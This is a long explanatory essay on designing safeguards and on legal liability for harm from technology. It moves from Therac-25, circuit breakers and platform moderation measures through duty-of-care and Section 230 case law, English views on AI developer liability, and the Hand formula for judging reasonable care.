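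The software responded to the false reading as its designers had specified. Leveson and Turner had written in 1993 that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as conditions nobody planned for, and that the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors.

### Handing over to an inattentive person

Boeing relied on the pilots to counteract MCAS if it went wrong, but had not told them MCAS existed. Federal guidelines assumed a pilot would respond within four seconds. Courthouse News reports that the response took more than ten seconds in a simulator test, and that Boeing did not share the results with the FAA.

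A car that drives itself most of the time presents a similar problem when it hands control back to the driver. At 110 kilometres an hour it covers about 120 metres in four seconds and about 300 metres in ten. A driver who has been reading has to look up, work out what is wrong and choose a response before acting. Better automation can make the handover worse, because the driver has less practice and less reason to watch the road. A safer design warns the driver early and, if there is no response, slows the car and stops it somewhere out of traffic. Handing over can be reasonable during an automatic landing, because trained pilots are already watching the instruments and expecting to act.

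Slower decisions can have the same weakness. Spanish police officers nearly always accept VioGén's risk rating, perhaps because it is often right. But an officer who sees the rating before forming a judgment may be influenced by it, and is then not an independent safeguard in the sense used in the calculation above.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

Operators of markets and online platforms also build in ways to stop or slow activity. These safeguards affect many people who have done nothing wrong, so it matters what triggers them, who can override them and how much they disrupt legitimate users.

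US regulators and exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell by almost 23 percent in one day. Under the current rules, except late in the day, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. If it reaches 20 percent, trading ends for the day. No trader can override these thresholds. A halt harms investors who need to sell during it, but the thresholds are public, so they know the rules in advance.

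The 7 percent threshold halted trading on four days in March 2020, and the fall did not reach 13 percent on any of them. The halts may have calmed the market, although the falls might have stopped short of 13 percent anyway. In China, new rules in force in January 2016 stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. On 7 January the market crossed both thresholds within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the scheme that evening. One explanation is that investors who saw a halt coming hurried to sell before it trapped them. The second threshold was also so close to the first that they had little time to sell between the two. A badly chosen safe state can therefore speed up the failure it is meant to contain.

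### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

Slowing the spread of harmful posts may be more effective than removing them later. According to *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), Facebook posts receive 90 percent of their engagement within 30 hours. Even fairly quick removals prevented only 21 percent of the posts' predicted engagement.

WhatsApp encrypts messages from sender to recipient and cannot read them, so its safeguard depends on how often users have forwarded a message. In July 2018 the company limited forwarding to 20 chats at a time, and to five in India, where rumours about child abduction had led to lynchings. It extended the limit of five worldwide in January 2019 (Fortune, 2019). In April 2020 it limited the forwarding of messages that had already been forwarded many times to one chat at a time.

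If everyone forwards a message to as many chats as possible, the third round reaches 8,000 chats under a limit of 20, and 125 under a limit of five. But a chat may be a group with hundreds of members, any of whom can forward the message to five more chats, so it can still reach many people.

WhatsApp credited the limit of five with a 25 percent reduction in forwarded messages, according to The Jakarta Post (2020). Two weeks after the stricter limit of April 2020, WhatsApp reported a 70 percent fall in "highly forwarded" messages (The Next Web, *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits*, 2020). Both figures come from the company and count messages of all kinds, so they do not show how much harm the limits prevented.

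Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated a false message spreading like an infection, using data from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. Limits on forwarding slowed the spread about tenfold, and in some cases up to a hundredfold compared with WhatsApp's original limit of 256 chats. A sufficiently viral message still reached the entire network. The delay is therefore most useful if someone acts during it, and the researchers suggested temporarily restricting the forwarding of suspect content.

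Users cannot switch the limit off, but they can get round it, for instance by saving a video and sending it as a new one. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) examined about 10 million messages from Brazilian political groups and found that the restrictions were easy to circumvent and that 59 percent of the duplicated content that should have carried the "forwarded many times" label lacked it.

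The trigger also catches harmless messages. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) uses messages that users donated from nearly 6,000 groups in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. A fact-checker classified messages labelled "forwarded many times" and found 1,149 ordinary ones, such as greetings, adverts and local news, 401 containing misinformation, 111 containing hate speech and 116 containing propaganda. The researchers estimated that harmful messages reached about five times as many people as ordinary ones, and nearly twice as many as ordinary messages that had also gone viral. The limits were already in force, so these figures do not show how far the harmful messages would have spread without them.

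### Facebook's emergency measures

Before the US election of November 2020, Facebook prepared temporary restrictions that its staff called "break the glass" measures. Rosen (2021), the company's vice president of integrity, describes two of them in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*. Facebook limited the distribution of live videos that its software predicted might concern the election. It also let the software remove some posts before human review at a lower estimated probability of a rule violation than usual.

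Lowering the required certainty means removing more harmless posts. If the software correctly gives each of 1,000 posts a 95 percent chance of breaking the rules, removing them all takes down about 50 harmless ones. At 60 percent, it takes down about 400. Facebook may reasonably accept more mistakes in an emergency than in an ordinary week, provided that the emergency is real and the lower threshold ends with it.

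The measures seem to have had some effect. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) report in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made 63 emergency changes to its news feed. Around that time, the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent, though other events during the election may have affected that figure. A separate study led by Sandra González-Bailón found that exposure to misinformation generally fell in periods of intense moderation, according to the Annenberg School for Communication. Her co-author David Lazer told Northeastern University that the effects were "pretty dramatic", but that Facebook had changed too many things to tell which mattered.

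The emergency changes were active during part of a well-known experiment that found 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content in Facebook's algorithmic feed than in a chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that this result may therefore make the normal algorithm look better than it was.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that, according to an internal spreadsheet, Facebook reversed as many as 22 of the measures at some point after the election. Frances Haugen, the former employee who disclosed the documents, said the company had put growth ahead of safety. Rosen replied that Facebook had turned some measures off gradually, as warning signs such as spikes in reported content returned to earlier levels, and had kept many in place until the inauguration.

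The measures Facebook had withdrawn included freezing comments on some group posts and stopping groups from adopting names that denied the election result, according to Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*. On 6 January 2021, when rioters attacked the US Capitol, users reported posts that incited violence at about seven times the previous week's hourly rate. Fortune (2021) reports that managers approved several more measures later that day, after the violence had begun. Rosen called it absurd to blame the attack on how Facebook had handled one set of measures, and said responsibility lay with those who broke the law and those who incited them. Nobody knows whether keeping the measures would have made the attack smaller.

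The arrangement was still weaker than a stock-market circuit breaker. Facebook's managers could switch the measures on or off, and they had a commercial reason to want them off. The measures gave users no protection until managers agreed to act, unlike Westinghouse's automatic brake, which comes on unless air pressure holds it off. Facebook could have made them work more like the brake by publishing the triggers in advance and keeping the measures on until someone outside the company agreed that the danger had passed.

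### How safeguards decay

A safeguard may fail long before anyone needs it. Suppose a safety valve jams once in ten years on average, and only a test will reveal it. If engineers test the valve once a year, a jam will go unnoticed for about six months on average, so the valve will be out of action about 5 percent of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4 percent. To reach the one failure in 1,000 demands assumed earlier, the engineers would have to test it about once a week.

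A backup can also lose its independence from the main system. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. One software fault could then disable both the main system and its backup.

A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a safeguard has worked 3,000 times without failing, an engineer can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If AECL's figure of four in a billion applied to each treatment, the company would have needed about 750 million treatments without an error to support it with the same confidence. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

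Incident records can reveal problems that tests miss, but only if someone connects the reports. After the first Therac-25 overdose, in Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked the manufacturer, AECL, whether the machine could have caused it, and engineers told him it could not. In February 1986 AECL told a hospital in Washington State that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, although it had investigated the Hamilton injury the previous summer. Users learned about the accidents mostly from one another. US rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990. Leveson and Turner cite a government study which found the Food and Drug Administration knew of fewer than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

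Researchers who study online platforms have even less information. The exact timing and effects of most of Facebook's 63 changes are still not public, and Bagchi and colleagues used a dataset that, as they noted in 2024, the company had not updated since 2022. They think the European Union's Digital Services Act could allow independent researchers to audit such changes, if regulators enforce it properly.

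## Deciding whether the maker owed care when someone else did the harm

Suppose Facebook could have made the attack on the Capitol smaller by keeping its emergency measures on. To win a negligence claim, a police officer injured in the attack would still have to persuade a court that Facebook owed him a duty of care, even though a rioter injured him and he may never have used Facebook. Courts did not accept until the twentieth century that makers generally owe care to strangers, and they are still reluctant to impose a duty when another person commits the final act.

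### From contract partners to foreseeable users

In the nineteenth century, a maker usually owed care only to people it had a contract with. In the English case *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), a contractor had agreed with the Postmaster General to keep mail coaches in repair. A coach broke down and maimed its driver. The driver had no contract with the contractor, so the court rejected his claim. One judge warned that if the driver could sue, so could any passenger or even any passerby. American courts later made an exception for products that are dangerous by nature, such as a mislabeled jar of poison.

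*MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) greatly widened the exception. Buick had sold a car to a dealer, who sold it to Donald MacPherson. While MacPherson was driving, the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, and the car collapsed and threw him out. Another company had made the wheel, but there was evidence that Buick could have found the defect with a reasonable inspection. Buick argued that it owed care only to the dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, observed that the dealer was the one person almost certain not to use the car. He held that a maker owes a duty of care if its product is reasonably certain to endanger people when carelessly made and the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again.

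Other American courts followed, and some later extended the duty to bystanders. *Donoghue v. Stevenson* brought a similar change to British law in 1932.

### Why courts hesitate when someone else acts last

MacPherson was driving his car normally. If a criminal had stolen it and run somebody over, Buick would have had a much better defence, because the criminal would have chosen to do harm. People generally have no duty to control another adult's conduct or to rescue a stranger. Such a duty would also be hard to limit, because almost any product can help someone commit a crime, and a maker who had to prevent that would need to watch its customers closely or stop selling. But victims can seldom collect anything from a criminal in prison, and the maker may be the only party able to prevent the next injury cheaply.

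New York's highest court weighed these points in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). Relatives of people killed with handguns argued that gun makers had distributed guns carelessly, letting criminals get them. The court refused to recognise a duty. Each gun had passed through several hands before the shooting, the number of possible claimants was very large, and the relatives had not shown that more careful distribution would have kept the guns from the killers.

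Courts have hesitated in a similar way when the victim commits the final act. They traditionally treated suicide as a free choice, for which nobody else was liable. They made exceptions where a hospital or jail had the person in its care, or where the defendant's wrong had left the person unable to resist the impulse. (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's claim over her son's suicide, raises this question for chatbots.)

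A court reluctant to find the maker liable can rule that the maker owed no duty, or it can accept the duty and rule that the other person's act broke the chain of causation. Neither conclusion follows automatically from the fact that someone else did the harm. If the defendant was careless precisely because somebody was likely to misbehave, the misbehaviour is no excuse. For example, a hotel that puts a guest in a room with a broken lock cannot escape liability by arguing that a burglar chose to enter.

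### When courts have imposed a duty

Negligent entrustment means supplying something dangerous to a person whom the supplier knows, or should know, to be unfit to use it. Lending a car to a drunk friend is the standard example, but the rule can also apply to shops. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a man who had drunk a bottle of whiskey and most of a case of beer bought a rifle at a K-Mart in Florida. His handwriting was so bad that the clerk had to fill in the federal form for him. He then shot and paralysed his former girlfriend, Deborah Kitchen. The Florida Supreme Court held that a shop can be liable in these circumstances. Liability depends on what the supplier knew or should have known about the particular customer. A maker with millions of customers seldom knows that much about any one of them, but the operator of an online service may know enough about a user whose account has drawn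 repeated complaints.

Courts once held that bars were not liable for crashes caused by drunk customers, because they treated the drinking as the cause rather than the sale. The California Supreme Court abandoned that view in *Vesely v. Sager* (1971). A lodge owner had served a customer until after five in the morning, knowing that he would have to drive down a steep, winding road, and the customer hit another car. The court reasoned that drunk driving was exactly the danger that made it careless to keep serving him. In 1978 the state legislature restored bar owners' protection by statute, except when they serve obviously drunk minors. Most other states allow some claims against alcohol sellers.

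In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station with a large teenage audience ran a contest in which a disc jockey drove around in a red car while the station broadcast clues about where he was heading. The first listener to reach him and meet a condition won a small cash prize. Two teenagers in separate cars, who had just missed him at one stop, chased him along the freeway at up to 80 miles an hour. One of them forced another car onto the central divider, where it overturned and killed the driver. RKO, which owned the station, argued that it had no duty to control its listeners. The California Supreme Court held that this rule protects people who fail to prevent a danger, but the station had created one by setting off a race on public roads. The court upheld a $300,000 verdict.

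In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court refused to apply the same reasoning to a record company. A 19-year-old had shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music for hours, and his parents sued. The judges pointed out that the radio station had urged listeners to do something dangerous immediately, and that a record made years earlier had not.

A duty can also come from a special relationship with the person who does the harm. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California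 Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The judges accepted that confidentiality matters to treatment but decided that protecting a life matters more.

Four years later, the same court limited that duty in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county had released a violent young offender who had threatened to kill some child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The court found no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because he had not threatened any identifiable child. A claimant relying on *Tarasoff* against a chatbot company would have to argue that the company's access to a user's plans creates a relationship comparable to a therapist's with a patient, and probably also that the user had an identifiable target.

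Cases of amplified harm most resemble *Weirum*, in which the radio station KHJ gave its listeners a new reason to drive dangerously. The comparison is weaker if a platform only carries messages that people would have sent anyway.

### Why aiding wrongdoers is a different question

Two recent defeats for claimants in the US Supreme Court concern aiding and abetting, which requires more than carelessness.

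On New Year's Day 2017, a gunman killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul, and Islamic State claimed the attack. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute that covers anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to such an act. They alleged that the companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, failed to remove the group, and recommended its videos. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies' failure to stop the group was too passive and too remote from the attack to count as substantial assistance. The algorithms matched all kinds of content with users likely to watch it, and the relatives did not allege that the group had used the platforms to plan this attack.

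In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), also unanimous, Mexico argued that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to traffickers who supplied its drug cartels. It alleged that the makers kept supplying dealers they knew were breaking the law, and designed some guns to appeal to cartel members. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had shown indifference at most. It had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers assisted, and the designs also appealed to many lawful buyers.

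Neither decision settles what duty of care a company owes. Negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have foreseen and done, so a company can be negligent without meaning to help anyone do harm. The K-Mart clerk did not want anybody shot and would not have been an accomplice, but the shop could still be liable. *Taamneh* still helps defendants in negligence cases, because the Court remarked that the relatives had identified no duty to cut off customers who misuse a communication service.

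Mexico had to allege aiding and abetting because ordinary negligence was unavailable. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most civil claims against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products. Its exceptions include claims against a seller for negligent entrustment, and claims against a maker or seller that caused the harm by knowingly breaking a law on the sale or marketing of guns. The act also allows some claims over defective designs, but not where the gun went off because of a deliberate criminal act. Families of victims of the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting sued Remington under the exception for unlawful marketing, and its insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

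### Section 230

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable as a publisher for users' defamatory posts, because it screened some posts for offensive content. The ruling gave services a reason to screen nothing, and Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230. *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (Lindley, 2025), a New York appeal court opinion, sets out the test that most courts now use. The statute protects a defendant if (1) it provides or uses an interactive computer service, (2) the claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of information, and (3) somebody else provided that information.

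The parties usually dispute whether a claim treats the company as a publisher. The claim's name does not decide this, so a lawyer cannot avoid the statute by labeling a complaint about posts as a design defect claim.

In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let a negligent design claim go ahead against Snap, the maker of Snapchat. The app had a "speed filter" that let users print their current speed on a photo or video. Many wrongly believed the app would reward them for recording more than 100 miles an hour. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin reached 123 miles an hour with the filter open shortly before they hit a tree. All three died, and two of the families sued. Snap's alleged duty was to make a reasonably safe product, and it could have met that duty by removing the filter, without checking anything its users posted. The court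 did not decide whether Snap had been negligent.

In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), Matthew Herrick sued Grindr, a dating app for gay men, after his former boyfriend set up fake profiles of him and told other users that Herrick wanted violent sex and that any refusal was part of the game. About 1,100 men responded, and many turned up at Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick said that he and others had complained about 100 times. He argued that the app was defective because it could not effectively detect and exclude such a user. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that Section 230 barred the design claims because the harm came from what the former boyfriend had posted and from Grindr's failure to remove it.

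The two results are easier to reconcile if we compare what each company would have had to change. Snap needed only to withdraw a feature, while Grindr would have had to examine profiles and remove the false ones. This comparison does not decide every case, because a lawyer can describe almost any failure to remove content as a missing feature. It is also uncomfortable that Grindr arguably knew more about its abusive user than K-Mart knew about its customer. Section 230 lacks the gun statute's exception for negligent entrustment.

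Section 230 would make the video app's best safe state the hardest to demand in court. If the girl's parents argued that the app should have stopped recommending dieting clips, the company would answer that they were suing over which of other people's videos it chose to show. A complaint about endless autoplay would be closer to *Lemmon*, because the company could turn autoplay off without considering what any clip contained. But that change would help her less, since she could still tap on the same clips.

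A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 must still show that the maker owed a duty of care. That question arose in a separate Georgia case, after a driver allegedly using Snapchat's speed filter at more than 100 miles an hour hit Wentworth Maynard's car and badly injured him. A lower court held that Snap had no duty to protect people from a user's deliberate misuse. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), the Georgia Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a maker must take reasonable care in its design to reduce foreseeable risks, including risks from misuse, even when the injured person is not the user. Snap could still argue that the driver's conduct broke the chain of causation.

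### Are recommendations the platform's own speech?

Federal appeals courts have ruled differently on recommendation algorithms. Each court covers a group of states, and they can disagree until the Supreme Court settles the question.

Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after trying the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had put a video of it on her "For You" page. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit reasoned that TikTok's algorithm expressed the company's own choices about what to promote. That made the recommendation TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect, even though someone else had made the video. The judges suggested that TikTok might have had a better defence if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

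The Fourth Circuit took the opposite view in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The daughter of one of the nine Black people murdered at a church in Charleston in 2015 argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the killer. The court compared ranking posts to an editor choosing which articles go on the front page. It reasoned that publishers have always arranged other people's material, and that doing it with software makes no difference.

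Lindley and two colleagues followed *M.P.* in July 2025, over two dissents. In May 2022 a white teenager murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, and survivors and victims' relatives sued several social media companies. They claimed that addictive design and a steady supply of racist material had led him to the attack. Lindley objected that under *Anderson*, a platform would be liable for every defamatory post its algorithm recommended, which is close to the result Congress tried to prevent in 1996.

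The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) describes a middle position that the institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, put to New York's highest court. Under it, Section 230 would normally cover recommendations. It would not cover design decisions that a court can separate from publishing, or an algorithm that materially contributes to the alleged illegality in some way beyond amplifying speech. This position would help Nylah's family less than *Anderson* does, because amplification is a large part of what they complain about.

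New York's highest court dismissed the Buffalo claims by four votes to three on 23 November 2026, but avoided the disagreement over algorithms. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, explains that the claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan failed because the complaints did not identify those services' addictive features. The majority rejected the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit on proximate cause, finding that the shooter's acts were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain" and that the companies could not reasonably have foreseen them as a result of their design choices. The three dissenters would have let the claims against these three companies continue. They noted that the shooter had called himself an online "addict" in his diary, according to WGAU's *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo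 mass shooting* (2026).

This ruling may not help the companies much in other cases. A footnote limits it to circumstances in which the addictive features harmed the shooter and he then harmed others. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who supplied the fourth vote, agreed with the dissenters that the companies had allegedly "tortiously designed addictive products", so four of the seven judges accepted that part of the claim. She had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could connect a platform's design with harm to young users' mental health. She joined the majority because the shooter had planned the murders for a long time, and because basing liability on a mere correlation between social media use and a user's crime could make companies liable for almost anything. The girl with the eating disorder would not face that obstacle, since the app harmed her directly.

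In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Meta could not immediately appeal a lower court's refusal to apply Section 230, because the statute can defeat liability but does not give immunity from being sued (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warns that services will have to fight long and expensive cases before they can win. Meta can afford such cases more easily than a small forum can. Companies can still raise the defence later, and Meta has invoked it against the K.G.M. verdict, arguing that the young woman was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*).

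### The free-speech defence

If a recommendation is the company's own speech, the company loses the protection of Section 230 but may gain that of the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to punish speech, including through courts in private lawsuits. Lindley called this combination "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose".

The main authority is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute over Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms could moderate posts. Justice Kagan wrote that a company engages in expression when it chooses and arranges other people's posts by its own standards. In a footnote, she said she was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond solely to users' behaviour and apply no independent standards about content. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett doubted that an algorithm expresses anything on the company's behalf if it simply shows people whatever they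 seem to like.

The video app's recommender looks much like the algorithm in that footnote. Lindley thought the Buffalo claims did not fit the footnote because the complaints alleged that the companies had selected material to maximise the shooter's engagement. That distinction is doubtful, because a recommender can maximise viewing time without applying any standard about content, as an algorithm built to show people what they will watch does. Choosing an algorithm to keep people watching does not by itself make it an editorial policy.

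Free speech is also not a complete defence when a company's words foreseeably cause physical injury. RKO raised it in *Weirum*, and the court held that the station was not immune just because it had caused the injury through words. The defence works for most publishers, as it did for CBS over Osbourne's music, because courts worry that liability would lead publishers to suppress lawful work.

### Violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia

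The Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, had suffered discrimination and violence for decades before Facebook arrived there in 2011, so their claim against Meta is about making existing harm worse. Two Rohingya women sued in California over attacks on their villages. According to Forster, Parker and colleagues, the women allege that Meta arranged for phones to come with Facebook already installed and adjusted its algorithms to boost negative content. internetcases' *Ninth Circuit shuts down Section 230 argument* reports that they sued for negligence and strict product liability, and tried to avoid Section 230 by arguing that Myanmar's law should govern.

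The Ninth Circuit rejected the claims on 28 April 2026 in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (Nelson and Berzon, 2026). Judge Ryan Nelson's opinion for the court held that the alleged defects concerned how Facebook promoted or demoted users' posts, which is publishing (MediaPost, *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*). The lower court had dismissed the case without mentioning Section 230. Nelson and Judge Marsha Berzon each also wrote a separate opinion, and Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, criticises the judges for casting doubt on a statute that he thinks plainly applied. The women asked for a rehearing by a larger panel, which Meta was opposing in June 2026 (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

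A similar case in Kenya has gone further because Kenya has no equivalent of Section 230. In November 2021, during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, outside his home. Facebook posts had named him and made false accusations against him. His son Abrham says that he reported the posts and that Facebook did not remove them in time. Abrham, a former Amnesty International researcher and a Kenyan rights group sued Meta in Nairobi, where contractors had moderated Facebook posts from the region. They want a compensation fund of about $1.6 billion and changes to the algorithm. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power to hear a case against an American company. The High Court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case, but did not decide whether Meta was liable. The claim relies on rights in Kenya's constitution, so a victory would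 only indirectly support a duty of care in negligence.

### Platform design negligence

Pate (2025), in *Platform Liability for Platform Manipulation*, proposes that US courts apply ordinary negligence to the design of platforms. She is mainly concerned with fraud, such as romance scams. Under her proposal, a company would be liable if it knew or should have foreseen that its design would lead to injury and failed to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. Her example is a dating service that keeps suggesting an account to new users after several people have reported the account for fraud. Reasonable steps might include warning users who are messaging such an account, or investigating accounts that message hundreds of strangers a day.

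She compares the company to a restaurant whose managers know that one customer keeps shoving others as they collect hot coffee. The managers control the counter, even though they do not burn anybody themselves. The comparison is a good answer to the objection that someone else did the harm. It also distinguishes her claims from *Taamneh*, because the fraud takes place on the platform and the victim is one of its users.

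Section 230 is a harder problem for Pate. She argues that the statute protects decisions to restrict objectionable material, not design choices. But the courts in *Herrick* and *M.P.* relied on a separate part of the statute, the sentence about publishers and speakers, which does not mention restricting material. Her dating service also looks uncomfortably like Grindr, since both failed to act on complaints about particular users. She cites *Lemmon* as having found Snap liable, but the court only let the claim proceed.

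Her argument is stronger where the company adds something of its own. In *Wozniak v. YouTube* (2024), scammers had taken over popular YouTube channels to advertise fake cryptocurrency giveaways. A California appeal court said a claim based on the verification badges YouTube gave those channels could fall outside Section 230, because the badges were YouTube's own statements. The First Amendment is also less of an obstacle for her than in the Buffalo case, because *Moody* concerned feeds and scammers mostly use profiles and private messages.

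Even so, many fraud victims lose only money, and claimants can seldom recover purely financial losses in negligence. Pate acknowledges that tort law deals poorly with some of these injuries, so she also wants legislation, including rules that would stop companies from forcing victims into private arbitration.

### The English position on misuse of AI

English law has no equivalent of Section 230 that would block a negligence claim over an AI system at the outset, but a claimant must still establish a duty of care. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues). The statement does not bind courts, but they may find it persuasive because few English cases deal with harm from AI.

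Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the statement compares an AI developer to a knife manufacturer. The manufacturer knows that some buyers will stab people, but it is not generally liable, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. A developer is likewise unlikely to be liable for deliberate misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable.

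A&O Shearman's *AI liability* questions the comparison between AI developers and knife makers because misuse of an AI model can do far more damage than misuse of a knife. Unlike a knife maker, a developer can also keep control of its product after release, for instance by refusing requests or closing accounts. In *Dorset Yacht*, the officers' control over the young offenders who damaged a yacht was a reason to impose a duty. The Taskforce accepts that a developer might be liable for creating a "source of danger" by releasing a system without suitable safeguards, but expects such cases to be rare. *Begum v. Maran* (2021) gives some support for a wider duty. A company had helped to sell a ship for scrap, knowing that it would probably go to a dangerous yard in Bangladesh, and a worker there died. The Court of Appeal found it arguable that the company owed him a duty, even though others ran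 the yard.

The position changes if no human commits the final act. According to the statement, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, a developer or operator is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI system causes while acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. An AI system has no legal personality, so a court cannot shift the blame to it as it could to a criminal.

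A developer's duty also depends on its place in the supply chain. The maker of a tool for reading medical scans may owe care to patients if it should know that the tool makes errors which radiologists will struggle to notice. A company that supplies a general-purpose model for others to build on is less likely to owe a duty, because it can't easily foresee each use. The Taskforce thinks that an application developer may be more likely to have taken on a duty if it has sent out updates to address risks. This could discourage developers from fixing problems, much as the Prodigy ruling discouraged online services from screening posts. A&O Shearman expects developers to be more afraid of leaving a known danger alone, since that risks both more injuries and a finding that they were careless.

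## Judging whether the design was reasonable

When a court accepts that a maker owed care, it must still decide how much was enough. A maker could almost always have prevented a particular injury by spending more, so courts cannot call every omission careless. The best-known test of sufficient care comes from a dispute about a sunken barge.

### The Hand formula

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a pier in New York harbour with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug adjusted her mooring lines carelessly, and she drifted off with five other barges. She hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. Her attendant had left the previous afternoon and later invented an excuse for his absence.

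The companies responsible for the tug argued that the barge's owner should bear part of the loss. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is careless if

B < P × L.

For example, if a machine has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $500,000 injury, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. The maker should add a guard that removes the danger for $6,000 a year, but need not add one that costs $15,000.

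Hand put no figures into the formula. He noted that tugs were constantly moving barges around a crowded wartime harbour, so someone was likely to do it carelessly, but also that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He concluded that the owner should have kept an attendant aboard during daylight working hours. The owner therefore recovered only two thirds of its loss from the sinking, but all its loss from the collision, which the attendant could not have prevented.

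Juries rarely see the formula. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the formula is one way to explain the answer.

### One safeguard at a time

Suppose a product causes 12 serious injuries a year, each valued at $3 million. Safeguard A would cost $4 million a year and prevent three of them. With A in place, safeguard B would cost another $10 million and prevent two more.

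| Step | Added cost | Injuries prevented | Value of those injuries | Must the maker take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add A | $4 million | 3 | $9 million | Yes |
| Then add B | $10 million | 2 | $6 million | No |
| Both as one package | $14 million | 5 | $15 million | Seems so |

The package passes only because A's surplus of $5 million exceeds B's shortfall of $4 million. Bundling can also help a maker, which could combine a cheap safeguard with a very expensive one and reject both as too costly. A court should therefore ask what each further step would add.

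The exception is safeguards that only work together, which count as one safeguard. For example, a detector that finds long runs of dieting clips prevents nothing unless the video app also responds, and the app cannot respond without the detector.

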